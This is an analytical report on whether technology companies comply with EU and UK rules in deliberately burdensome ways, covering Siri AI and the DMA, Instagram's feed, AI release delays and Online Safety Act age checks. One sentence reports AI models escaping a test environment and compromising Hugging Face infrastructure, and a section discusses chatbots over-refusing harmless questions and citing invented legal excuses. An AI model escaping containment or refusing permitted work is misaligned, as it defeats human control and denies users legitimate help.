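On 8 June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, and announced the same day that EU users wouldn't get it on iPhones and iPads. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) lists what they would miss, including an app for returning to past conversations, writing tools and a new camera mode. Apple Watches wouldn't get Siri AI either, because they need a paired iPhone that has it. Macs and Apple's Vision Pro headset would still get it because the Commission has not designated their operating systems under the DMA (Lefebvre, *Siri AI en Europe*, 2026).

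The Mac launch supports Apple's claim that the DMA caused the delay, since Europeans can use the same assistant on a device the law doesn't cover. It also means Apple's security worry is about rival assistants, not its own. Siri AI can read messages and act inside other apps, and the DMA would entitle competitors to equivalent access. Apple points to research in which attackers hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. It proposed a "Trusted System Agent", a layer of software between rival assistants and a user's data, which it would roll out over 18 months while Siri AI was already on sale.

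The Commission says that Apple did not propose a concrete way to comply and only requested an exemption of at least 18 months. It considers such an exemption unlawful and fears that it would entrench Apple while the market for AI assistants is still forming. According to Politis' *Apple-EU Clash Deepens Over New AI-Powered Siri*, Apple had suggested the agent in November 2025 but wanted approval before starting to build it. It's reasonable to want that assurance before a big engineering project, and the DMA lets a gatekeeper ask the Commission to assess planned measures, although the Commission may decline.

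Regnier said the decision not to launch was "Apple's and Apple's only", as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. The Commission has similarly corrected Google. Google removed a link to Google Maps from its search results in March 2024 in an effort to comply with the DMA, and the Commission says in its Q&A that it neither endorsed nor imposed the change.

Some Europeans blamed the law anyway. Gruber (2026), a blogger who considers the EU's policy "indefensible on practical grounds", quotes a press report that officials had received hundreds of emails accusing Brussels of depriving Europeans of a new technology. A Commission spokesperson had also received death threats. A few hundred emails from a population of about 450 million is weak evidence of a backlash, though, and people who blamed Apple had less reason to write to the Commission. Markeviciute (2026) argues that the delay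 turned the DMA "from a Brussels bubble debate into a consumer issue". In Seattle, by contrast, the public seems to have blamed the delivery companies rather than the law.

Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, reports that critics think Apple is deliberately withholding the assistant from Europe to put pressure on the EU. The critics are inferring that motive, and the decision also hurts Apple, which has to sell European iPhones without their main new feature. Apple has also had delays that EU rules didn't cause. MacRumors (2026) reports that it agreed to pay $250 million to settle an American lawsuit over Siri's delayed launch. Since Apple struggled to finish its own assistant, it may well struggle to build safe access for other companies' assistants.

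Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had a "constructive" call with the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, according to Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook* of 1 July. In mid-August Apple still had no date for launching Siri AI on European iPhones and iPads, Lefebvre wrote. The iOS 27.2 update of 26 October added languages to Siri AI, but that does not mean it became available in more countries.

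### Does Article 13 cover a feature that never launches?

Article 13 is the DMA's anti-circumvention clause. Paragraph 4 bars gatekeepers from undermining effective compliance with the DMA through contracts, commercial terms, technology, interface design or any other means. Paragraph 6 bars them from degrading their main services for people who use their rights under it, or making those rights "unduly difficult" to use.

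Both paragraphs fit the early disputes. A fee that makes rival stores uneconomic could undermine the duty to allow them, and complicated settings could make it unduly difficult to install one. Paragraph 6 fits Meta's advertising even more closely. Meta at first made people either accept personalised ads or pay, which the Commission ruled in April 2025 had broken the DMA. Meta had already added a free option with less personalised ads in November 2024, but people who choose it also get "ad breaks" that interrupt them. Meta says it needs the breaks because these ads are less relevant and so worth less to advertisers, but people who choose less tracking still get a worse service.

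Article 13 is much harder to apply to Siri AI. Paragraph 4 protects the duties elsewhere in the DMA, and the interoperability duty requires Apple to give rivals the same functions that its own products have. If Apple's assistant doesn't have a function on European iPhones, rivals have nothing to match. Paragraph 6 protects people who use their rights, but Apple has withheld Siri AI from every iPhone owner in the EU, including those who never wanted another assistant. Apple also hasn't taken away anything that users already had.

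"Any behaviour" in Article 13 could be read to include holding back a feature to extract an exemption, but that would turn a ban on evasion into a duty to launch products, and the Commission itself says that the decision to launch is the gatekeeper's alone. Article 13 would be more likely to apply if Apple gave Siri AI only to people who kept it as their default assistant, or launched it and withdrew it as soon as a rival asked for access.

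Google was in a weaker position because its Gemini assistant was already using Android's functions, so it couldn't avoid sharing them by declining to launch the assistant. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must share these functions with other AI services, and it proposed measures in April. Bruegel (2026) expected a binding decision by 27 July.

### A Dutch court and Instagram's feed

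Users don't always have to wait for the Commission to act. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on how platforms treat content and users, requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. It also bans deceptive design. Ašmane and McNamee (2025) describe how Meta met the first requirement on Instagram for Android. People had to go through several menus to find the alternative feed, and they lost access to direct messages while using it. The app returned to the personalised feed each time they reopened it.

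Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta. On 2 October 2025 an Amsterdam court found Meta in breach of the DSA and gave it two weeks to offer Dutch users a lasting choice. Meta then won a postponement until 31 December. Bits of Freedom had wanted the change before the Dutch election on 29 October, so the delay removed much of the ruling's immediate benefit.

Ašmane and McNamee call Meta's conduct "malicious semi-compliance", but the obvious motive was to keep users in the feed that uses their data, and there is no sign that Meta wanted them to resent the DSA. The court still kept the rule and ordered a better interface, as a regulator would have to do against strategic compliance. Facebook's mandatory DSA audit had not treated making users repeat their choice as a problem.

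### What the responses achieved

| Burden | Response | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple planned to remove web apps | Talks | 15 days | Apple kept them |
| Apple restricted steering | €500 million fine | 13 months after the DMA applied in full | New terms, and an appeal |
| Other brands' devices worked less well with iPhones | Specification decision | 6 months to decide, longer to carry out | Apple has to open nine functions |
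| Apple withheld Siri AI | Talks and a public rebuttal | No launch date after two months | Planned for Macs and Vision Pro headsets but not iPhones or iPads, as of mid-August 2026 |
| Instagram kept resetting the feed | Dutch lawsuit | Two years after the rule applied, plus the postponement | Court ordered a lasting choice |

The EU's quickest response also took the fewest resources, and it came before users had lost anything. Once a company had put a burdensome design in place, the authorities needed months or years to change it. A fine of 0.15% of revenue does little to make up for a delay that lets a company keep collecting its usual commissions.

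Users have gained something from the DMA. The Commission cites a report by Mozilla that use of its Firefox browser on iPhones roughly doubled in France and Germany after the law made Apple show people a screen asking which browser they wanted. Apple calls that screen an unnecessary interruption, though in this case the law itself requires it.

Enforcement has taken a lot of time and effort from nearly everyone involved. Apple says it has had more than 200 meetings with the Commission and that its staff have spent thousands of hours on compliance. Ašmane and McNamee say the case against Meta took "immense resources" from civil society, although it changed the feed only for Dutch users. A group elsewhere in the EU that wants the same change may have to persuade its own court or wait for the Commission to act.

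## In what ways could AI developers make users feel the cost of safety and transparency rules?

Most duties in AI safety laws produce only paperwork, so a developer that wanted people to resent those laws would have to use the few duties whose effects users see, or change where it sells its product or what it charges. The third column of the table describes what a company could do, whether or not any company has done it.

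| Duty or lever | Light version | Needlessly burdensome version | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | One clear notice at the start | A full-screen notice before every answer | How many notices appear per hour, and how long each one blocks the screen |
| Age checks | An age estimate, with an appeal for adults it gets wrong | An identity document from every adult | Who has to show a document, and whether another method was available |
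| Safeguards | Refusing only dangerous requests | Refusing whole subjects with "the law does not allow me to answer" | How often the chatbot refuses the same harmless questions in different countries |
| Documentation | A short summary next to the model's other documents | Thousands of pages without an index | Where the document is, and whether a reader can find a given fact in it |
| Availability | A short delay while the company finishes its checks | No release in the region, and no date for one | Launch dates by country, and what changed before the launch |
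| Price | Compliance costs spread over all prices | A surcharge named after the law | How the surcharge compares with the cost of complying |

### Notices and reminders

New York's companion-chatbot law requires a notice at the start of an interaction, but the notice need not appear more than once a day (reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). A New Yorker who has five short conversations with a companion in one day needs to see only one notice.

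Two law firms describe a stricter requirement. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* refers to a notice at the start of each session, and Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* refers to one at the beginning of each interaction. An operator that relied on either description would show five notices. Morrison Foerster also says the notice must describe the AI as a program that can't feel human emotions, which isn't in the statute's section on notifications. So an operator could exceed the law by following a lawyer's summary, and it would have little reason to cut back, since Manatt puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million for a year of violations.

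Some of the annoyance is deliberate. The governor's announcement, which Flack Broadcasting reposted as *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, lists the reminders under "Interrupt extended use", so the lawmakers are responsible for the interruption after three hours.

California's legislators considered a similar rule and then narrowed it. The draft summarised by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have required a notice to every user at the start and another at least every three hours. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the final law keeps the reminders only for known minors and applies a reasonable-person test for everyone else. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, requires the reminders "by default", which may allow a setting that turns them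 off.

An operator that sent three-hour reminders to every adult in California would be following the draft that legislators abandoned, but it might have an innocent reason, such as using one design for both states. The law firm Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) suggests that companies consider giving notice even if most people already know what it would tell them, because the law doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test and companies may face civil claims. Fear of liability is therefore a documented source of pressure to give too many notices.

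A company could also defend a notice that blocks the screen on the grounds that people ignore it less often than one shown in a strip, as Nouwens and colleagues found with consent banners. That is a reason to block the screen once, but a poor reason to do so before every answer, since someone who has just dismissed the notice already knows what it says.

### Age checks

California's chatbot law, SB 243, doesn't require companies to collect identity documents from adults. Its protections for minors apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. An operator that demanded a passport from every user and said SB 243 required it would be misdescribing the law.

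OpenAI chose a lighter design for ChatGPT. The age-estimation system it introduced in January 2026 treats users as under 18 when the evidence is unclear, but adults wrongly classified as minors can restore full access with a selfie. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2025 that the company might also ask for identity documents in some cases or countries, which he considered a worthwhile compromise on privacy.

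Whether a document check is needlessly burdensome depends partly on how often the age estimates are wrong. As an invented example, suppose a service has 10 million adult users and 1 million teenage users, and its estimator mistakes 5% of the adults for minors and 10% of the teenagers for adults. If users can appeal the estimate, 500,000 adults have to prove their age, and 100,000 teenagers are treated as adults. If the service instead asks everyone for a document, another 9.5 million adults have to show one. Even if the check catches all 100,000 teenagers, that is 95 additional adults for each teenager caught.

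A legislature worried about teenage suicide, or a company facing lawsuits over it, might accept that burden. The case that the company was acting strategically would be stronger if it already had an accurate age estimator, used it in other places, and demanded documents only where it was fighting the law.

### Refusals

The crisis rules in the companion laws leave operators much discretion. When a user expresses thoughts of suicide, a chatbot can comply by giving a hotline number and continuing the conversation. It could also end any conversation that mentions suicide, including one with a student writing an essay on *Hamlet*, and say that California law forbids the subject.

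The law itself may encourage some of this breadth. The Future of Privacy Forum says operators must also have procedures to prevent "content related to suicidal ideation or self-harm", and a nervous lawyer could take "related to" to cover the essay. EU law gives companies even more discretion, requiring providers of the riskiest models to reduce serious dangers but mostly letting them choose how. If a chatbot cited the AI Act when refusing a school chemistry question, the company would have chosen that limit itself.

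Refusal rates differ widely between models for reasons unrelated to any particular law. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of models that invent the names of software packages, recorded refusals in 1.27% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 18.77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.51% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The two Claude models come from the same company, Anthropic, and are subject to the same laws. Some of the refusals may have been sensible, so the figures don't measure excessive caution. But given this variation, a high refusal rate alone is not evidence that a company is trying to discredit a law.

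A better test would be to send the same harmless questions to the same model from several countries. If the model refused only where a disputed law applied, the cause would probably be either the law or the company's response to it. The wording of a refusal is less reliable evidence, because a language model can make up a legal excuse that nobody at the company wrote. A tester would need to see the excuse many times, or find it in the company's instructions to the model.

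### Training summaries

The AI Act's public summary of training content is meant to help people such as copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. A developer could include so much detail that these readers struggle to find the answer, but so far critics have complained that developers disclose too little.

AIAL, a Dublin research lab that studies AI accountability, looked for the summaries when enforcement began. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that they were very hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. AIAL graded 38 of the summaries and gave most a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

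The required template has a question about which web domains a developer crawled, but no provider named specific sites. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without specifying the version. Google covered whole families of models with one document, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries that often revealed important differences.

AIAL accuses most providers of trying to "box-tick" their way out of their obligations, which would be cosmetic or creative compliance. Developers have reasons to be vague about their data, including trade secrets and copyright lawsuits, and AIAL notes that the summaries mention none of the data sources now in litigation. Vague summaries would also be a poor way to turn people against the rule, because they mainly frustrate copyright holders and researchers, who are likely to ask for stricter enforcement.

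### Models and features that reached Europe late

Withholding a product is the burden with the most evidence. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7%. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

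GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets. It tentatively attributes 56 to regulation and nine to other causes, such as computing shortages, language support and unfinished products. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

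GovAI inferred the reasons for the 56 cases from public sources, which makes strategic compliance hard to detect. A company that withheld a model to embarrass lawmakers would give the same public explanation as one whose lawyers were worried, so the cases could include both.

The overall pattern looks more like caution than protest. The UK has much the same data protection law as the EU but had fewer delays, which GovAI attributes to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance. Delays also became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached the EU late, although the EU was then negotiating changes to its AI and data laws and would have paid attention to a protest. Europeans can also lose access to models for other reasons. GovAI notes that American export controls made Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models.

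However, a model can reach Europe on time while the features built on it arrive late. In April 2026 OpenAI launched a feature of Codex, its coding agent, for some Mac users but not for those in the EU, the UK or Switzerland, "while we learn where it helps most", according to a copy of its announcement on traeai. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* (2026) later listed another function, which lets the AI operate a Windows computer, as unavailable in the same countries at launch. PulseAugur's *OpenAI expands Codex features to Europe* records the arrival of computer use and several other Codex features there, in mid-June.

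Neither launch notice gave a law as the reason. The list of countries also includes the UK and Switzerland, where the AI Act and the DMA are not law, so a protest against EU rules seems less likely. Both countries have data protection laws similar to the GDPR, which makes a privacy review a more likely reason.

The waits for some better-known products varied a lot:

| Product | First launch | Arrival in the EU | Wait |
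|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, web app | March 2024 | May 2024 | 71 days |
| Meta AI, an assistant in Meta's apps | 2023 | March 2025 | More than a year |
| ChatGPT's improved memory | April 2025 | May 2025 | About four weeks |
| Dots, OpenAI's always-on assistants, on personal plans | Late September 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Just over two months |
| Muse, Meta's always-on assistant | 8 September 2026 | 7 December 2026 | 90 days |

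GovAI says developers who used Claude 3 Opus through Anthropic's programming interface got it at the same time as Americans, so only the consumer app was late. LatestLY's *OpenAI's Rollout of ChatGPT Memory Improvements to Plus and Pro Users* (2025) quotes OpenAI's post announcing that European subscribers had the memory feature. OpenAI also left the EU out of the initial release of Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and The Decoder reported in early 2025 that the company was still working on an EU release.

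*OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) gives no legal reason for the European delays to Dots and Muse. OpenAI at first kept Dots from personal subscribers in the EU, the UK and Switzerland but offered it more widely on business plans. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced Muse's European launch five days after OpenAI's. Anthropic's Claude Duet, a research preview since October, had not reached European consumers when Faisal wrote on 3 December.

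None of these products had to wait for a change in the GDPR. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reported in July that the European Parliament was still considering the data reform, which isn't law yet. If a company withholds a product to get a law changed and then launches it under the same law, its pressure has failed. A simpler explanation for a two- or three-month wait is that the company was finishing its checks or had planned to launch in Europe later, and wasn't applying pressure.

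### Meta's long wait

Meta AI is harder to explain this way. Meta released its AI features in the United States in 2023 and planned to train its models on public posts by adult European users. It paused the European rollout in 2024 after talks with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which regulates Meta under the GDPR. Silicon Republic's *Meta AI coming to Europe months on from DPC request* quotes Meta calling this "a step backwards for European innovation". When the assistant launched in Europe in March 2025, Meta blamed the delay on Europe's "complex regulatory system".

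Maginative's *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities* reports that Meta said the model behind the European assistant had not been trained on data from its EU users. So Meta could launch an assistant without the disputed training, and perhaps could have done so earlier. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that X gave up the same kind of training for Grok after the Irish regulator took it to court.

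Meta also wanted the law changed. In September 2024 it drafted an open letter that more than 50 companies signed, including Ericsson, Klarna and Spotify. According to the think tank CEPA, which quotes the letter, the signatories gave policymakers a choice between "modernizing GDPR legislation" and watching others build on technologies that Europeans wouldn't have. Meta withheld a version of its Llama model that could handle images, sound and video, and blamed the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation.

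Meta blamed the rules for the delay, sought to change them, and may have had a less burdensome option. But it also had a commercial reason to fight over the training data. The letter argued that models trained without European data wouldn't understand European languages and culture, and Meta presumably wanted a better assistant to help it sell advertising. In April 2025, Meta announced that it would start training on public posts after all, as Fortune's *Meta is once again playing with fire in Europe* (2025) reported.

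That also happened without a change in the GDPR. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) says the regulator's talks with technology companies led a number of them to add safeguards before launching in the EU. Meta's pause is consistent with bargaining over one regulator's demands, and the public evidence doesn't establish that Meta chose the delay to make Europeans dislike the law.

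According to CEPA, many European policymakers suspect American companies of slowing launches to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. Whether the suspicion is right may not matter much if officials are willing to wait. Vera Jourová, the EU commissioner who led work on the GDPR, told CEPA that new technologies might come "one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else". To put much pressure on an official who has already accepted a six-month delay, a developer would have to withhold the product for longer and lose more European revenue.

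### A surcharge named after the law

None of the AI laws described here specifies how a developer must recover its compliance costs. The developer could raise every customer's price slightly, or it could add a separate "AI Act compliance fee" to European bills, much as DoorDash added a "regulatory response fee" in Seattle.

A named fee can be honest if it roughly matches the cost. Suppose a developer has 50 million paying users in the EU and spends €20 million a year on complying with the Act, or 40 cents per user. If it charged each of them €2 a month, it would collect €1.2 billion a year, 60 times what it spent. These figures are invented, and an outsider would struggle to find out what a real developer spends on compliance. Seattle's council had the same trouble with the delivery fees.

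Comparing European and American prices wouldn't settle whether a developer charges European users extra for complying with AI law. European prices usually include value-added tax of around 20%, while American prices usually leave out sales tax. A subscription can therefore look more expensive in Paris even if the developer adds no charge for compliance.

### Duties that users never meet

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the EU's AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). Telling the AI Office didn't slow ChatGPT down or add a step for users. Users are just as unlikely to notice the annual reports that California requires from companion-chatbot operators, because those go to the state's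 Office of Suicide Prevention.

A developer would find it hard to annoy users with reports like these. It could email every customer about every incident and say the law required the emails, but that would publicize its own failures. Making its safety framework extremely long would annoy few customers, because most wouldn't open it.

Safety evaluations give developers a slightly better excuse, because they take time and cost money. A developer can say that testing has delayed a launch or raised a price, and outsiders rarely know how long the tests took or what they cost. But the excuse works badly when the delay affects only one region. A developer that already sells a model in the United States and blames safety testing for its absence from Europe has to explain why it sold the model to Americans before finishing the tests.

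## How can strategic compliance be told from caution or technical limits?

A company that fears a fine and a company that wants a law repealed can release the same product, so outsiders have to infer the motive from what they can see. Britain's Online Safety Act is a good test of how well they can do this. From 25 July 2025, it required platforms to check users' ages before showing them pornography and some other material. Within days, platforms had put lawful posts behind age checks. Some observers blamed caution, others sabotage, and others a badly written law.

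### Innocent reasons for a heavy burden

The Act lets Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, fine a platform up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Open Rights Group's *Joint Briefing*, which several British digital rights groups prepared for a parliamentary debate, argues that fines on this scale, combined with vague definitions of harmful content, lead platforms to restrict more content than the law requires.

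An invented example shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a filter finds a post that has a 1% chance of falling under the rule. Showing the post earns the platform 10p in advertising, and wrongly showing a prohibited one costs it £50 in expected fines. The expected penalty for showing this post is therefore 50p, which is more than the 10p it would earn, so the platform restricts it. The platform will restrict every similar post for the same reason, although about 99 in 100 of them will be lawful.

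Engineering cost can have the same effect, because it is cheaper to restrict a whole section of a site than to judge each post in it. Running one product worldwide can also be cheaper than running a separate version for each country. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, has warned that the Act's strictest category could require it to apply identity checks globally, according to Open Rights Group. When a burden also falls on people in countries without the disputed law, it is usually a sign that the company is saving money, since inconveniencing users in Brazil would not help it turn British voters against a British law.

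Crude compliance can also result from haste. Ofcom published its main statement on protecting children in April 2025, three months before the duties began. A team with three months may well choose the crudest filter that works and plan to improve it later.

### Tests a regulator could run

| Evidence | What would point to strategy | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals under the same rule | They comply with a lighter design | Their products work differently, or they are breaking the law |
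| The same company in other countries | It uses the heavy design only where it is fighting the law | The local law is stricter |
| The company's earlier design | It dropped a lighter version that already met the rule | The old version had failed in some way |
| Rejected options | Managers knew of a cheaper, lighter design and refused it | Lawyers thought it too risky |
| Messages to users | They blame the law for more than it requires | Someone wrote a vague notice in a hurry |
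| Behaviour after new guidance | The burden stays after the regulator calls it unnecessary | Redesign takes time |
| Internal documents and design experiments | Managers chose a version because it made users angry at the law | The same version also worked best |

Most of these tests can show that a burden was avoidable, but only the internal records give direct evidence of why the company chose it. Outsiders may not see those records unless a whistleblower releases them, as happened with Facebook's Australian news block.

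Records of design experiments may be even more useful than emails, because companies routinely try several versions of a screen on different groups of users and measure the results. If a company tested two notices that informed people equally well, and launched the one that produced three times as many complaints about the law, it would need a good explanation. A regulator could also run such an experiment to find out whether a lighter notice would have worked.

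### Combining the evidence

No single test can conclusively tell strategic compliance from caution or technical limits, so a regulator has to combine several imperfect ones. In an invented example, 1,000 companies are accused of strategic compliance and 10% of them, or 100, are guilty.

1. An avoidable excess burden turns up in 80% of the strategic cases and 40% of the innocent ones. That leaves 80 strategic companies and 360 innocent ones, so the chance that a company with such a burden is acting strategically is 80 ÷ 440, or about 18%.
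2. A repeal campaign built on that burden turns up in 60% of the strategic cases and 10% of the innocent ones. Of the companies that remain, 48 strategic ones and 36 innocent ones also ran a campaign, and the chance rises to 48 ÷ 84, or about 57%.

The campaign does most of the work here because innocent companies rarely run one, whereas they often impose excess burdens.

But the second step assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that an innocent company with an excess burden is no more likely to campaign than one without. That's doubtful, because an expensive, confusing law will cause companies to comply clumsily and also give them an honest reason to complain. If 30% of the innocent companies with an excess burden campaigned, that would be 108 companies instead of 36, and the final figure would be about 31%. It's a similar mistake to treat a notice and a press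 release that both blame the law as separate evidence, since the same person may have written both.

The starting figure, the share of accused companies that are guilty, matters as much. If it were only 2%, the original two steps would raise the probability of guilt to about 20%. Nobody knows the true share for AI developers or for anyone else.

### Blocked posts on X and Reddit

A week after the British age checks began, BBC's *Some Gaza and Ukraine posts blocked under new age checks* reported that X and Reddit were restricting a wide range of lawful material for people who hadn't proved their age. X restricted a video of a man in Gaza searching rubble for his family's bodies, though no bodies were visible, and footage of a drone exploding over Ukraine. It also restricted a speech about grooming gangs that the Conservative MP Katie Lam gave in Parliament, though anyone could watch the speech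 on Parliament's website.

X told users in a notice, "Due to local laws, we are temporarily restricting access to this content". This was misleading for the Gaza video, because the Act didn't require an age check for it. Meanwhile, X's owner, Elon Musk, was telling followers that the law's purpose was "suppression of the people".

An adult may have been unable to get past the notice. The Guardian's *Social media battles and barbs on both sides of Atlantic* found no way to reach an age check on X, which seemed to be treating many users as children until its system was ready. Reddit offered a check, as did the other social media services that Ofcom later examined. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that five of nine asked for one only when someone tried to open restricted material, while the other four inferred age from behaviour and asked for proof in doubtful cases.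 The median cost of a check was about 6p across the companies for which Ofcom could estimate it.

So X probably had a less restrictive option than a block users couldn't get past. But a simple age check doesn't help a platform decide which posts need one, and X got that decision wrong. The comparison with rivals is also skewed. The BBC found its examples mostly on X and Reddit because those platforms label what they restrict, while Meta gives teenagers a separate type of account, so its restrictions are much harder for outsiders to see.

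There are signs that X was using a crude automatic filter. YouGov's *How have Britons reacted to age verification* noted that the Financial Times had found X blocking a post about an opinion poll on the age checks because its title contained the word "pornography". The same kind of filter would catch Lam's speech, which described a rape in graphic terms. X lifted the warning on the Gaza video after the BBC asked about it. That is consistent with a mistake, but a company caught over-applying the rules on purpose might have done the same.

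In August X published a statement accusing regulators of a "heavy-handed approach". ICT Business' *X Claims UK Online Safety Law Is a Threat to Free Speech* reports that the company also complained about tight timelines and the cost of compliance. The government replied that platforms had had several months to prepare and shouldn't "hide behind deadlines", according to City AM's *Government defends Online Safety Act after X claims it threatens free speech*.

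X's statement is weaker evidence than the campaign in the invented example, because it called for a "more balanced, collaborative approach" rather than repeal. Musk also opposed the Act so firmly that the attacks would probably have come however well X's filter worked. The dependence problem applies here too, because hostility to a law makes strategic compliance more likely but also leads a company to complain when its compliance is merely bad.

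Reddit restricted forums about cider and home brewing, according to The Critic's *The perverse outcomes of the Online Safety Act*, and the Guardian found age checks on forums about pet care and alcohol abuse. Muffett, in *But Prof Livingstone noted that it was possible that the companies are*, offers the technical explanation that Reddit can mark an entire forum as adults-only but doesn't label individual posts, so harmless discussions go behind the age check along with anything harmful.

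One way to tell could be to check whether the cider forum already carried an adults-only label before July 2025. If it did, Reddit simply attached an age check to an existing label. But if the label was new that month, someone at the company or a volunteer moderator decided that a forum about cider needed one.

### Pornhub's partial exit

Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, complied with the age checks at first, then stopped accepting new British users on 2 February 2026. It said it would no longer take part in a "failed system", according to Hall's *Pornhub to restrict access for UK users from next week*. People who had already proved their age kept their access.

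Aylo had already blocked France and 22 American states over similar laws, according to Biometric Update's *Aylo says OSA makes business impossible, blocking adult content sites*. So it wasn't singling out Britain, but it may have been using the same pressure wherever websites were made responsible for checking age. Aylo wanted the check to happen on the user's phone or computer instead. In May it reopened Pornhub to British iPhone and iPad users whom Apple had verified as adults. Figueiredo (2026) called this a partial reversal in *Pornhub reopens UK access via Apple age checks*.

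Aylo also had a strong commercial reason to leave. It said British traffic to Pornhub had fallen by more than 75%, according to Attitude's *Pornhub owner reverses age restrictions some UK users*. Ofcom found that some sites without age checks had gained visitors, so Aylo was losing business to competitors that ignored the law. Even a 6p check can matter to a free site that earns very little from each visitor. The Age Check Certification Scheme replied in its *Statement* that effective checks were possible, but it certifies such checks and so has an interest in saying this.

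The new arrangement may not satisfy the Act. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that Ofcom opened an investigation in September into whether Aylo had examined Apple's system carefully enough before relying on it.

### The hobby forums and the repeal petition

Volunteers who closed small forums are the least likely to have been complying strategically, since they lost the forums they were trying to keep, and they had plenty to fear. Gilbert (2025), in *Should the government repeal the Online Safety Act?*, tried to follow Ofcom's instructions as a forum owner would and found an 84-page guide to risk assessment, a 33-page record-keeping form and links that led back to one another.

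The number of forums that closed is disputed. The Labour MP Lewis Atkinson, introducing the parliamentary debate that December, said that 300 had reportedly gone offline or moved to larger platforms such as Facebook (Parallel Parliament, *Westminster Hall*, 2025). Gilbert cites the technology lawyer Neil Brown, who counted 22 closures. Atkinson's figure includes forums that moved, which may explain some of the gap. Another MP, Anneliese Dodds, looked up some of the sites said to have suffered and found that one encouraged suicide and another was still running.

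Two of the best-known sites that closed, a London cycling forum and The Hamster Forum, had reopened by September 2025. One would expect this if the owners had closed them out of caution and then learned that the risk was smaller than they feared.

Baynham (2025), in *Repeal the Online Safety Act*, petitioned Parliament to repeal the law because hobby sites like these forums couldn't afford to comply. The petition opened on 22 April, three months before the age checks, so the blocked posts on X can't have caused it, but they may have helped it grow. Atkinson said signatures rose notably after the checks began, and UK Parliament's *Repeal the Online Safety Act* (2025) shows a final total of 550,137.

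On 28 July, three days into the new regime, the government answered that it had no plans to repeal the Act. It said a forum with low risks needed only basic measures, such as clear terms, a complaints tool and a named person responsible for compliance. Ofcom promised to take a "sensible approach" to small services that posed little risk. Neither would exempt small services altogether, because some small forums exist to encourage suicide or self-harm.

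The wider public was much less hostile than the petition suggests. YouGov found 80% support for age checks just before they began and 69% six days afterwards. Some of that drop may come from a change in the question's wording, from "pornography websites" to sites that "may contain" pornographic material. Eight months on, YouGov found 75% support.

That poll also gives a rough idea of how encountering the checks affected opinion. Among men who had come across them, 57% supported them, compared with 63% of all men. Half of men had come across them, so support among the other half must have been about 69%. That is a 12-point gap, but men who visit pornography sites may have disliked the idea before they saw a check.

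People can also support a rule while avoiding its burden, and those who can get round it in two minutes have little reason to campaign against it. Ipsos' *Britons back Online Safety Act's age checks, but are sceptical of effectiveness* found that 69% supported age checks but only 14% would submit proof of age to a pornography site. Many apparently used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025), the minister Ian Murray said that daily use of VPN apps had doubled to about 1.5 million before falling to 1 million by the end of September.

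Nigel Farage's Reform UK party promised to scrap the Act, but in June 2026 the government announced a ban on some social media for under-16s, which will require more age checks.

### Caution, protest or bad drafting?

Those who suspected a protest compared the blocked posts with the text of the Act. Petley (2025), in *The Press and the Online Safety Act*, pointed out that the Act did not require an age check for the footage in question, and added with some sarcasm that "only a cynic" would suspect Musk of adjusting X's algorithms to discredit the law. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who studies children's digital rights, told the BBC it was "possible that the companies are over-blocking to undermine the Act", but also said they might get better at judging content with time. Muffett, replying to her remark about over-blocking, thought platforms were just trying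 to avoid angering regulators.

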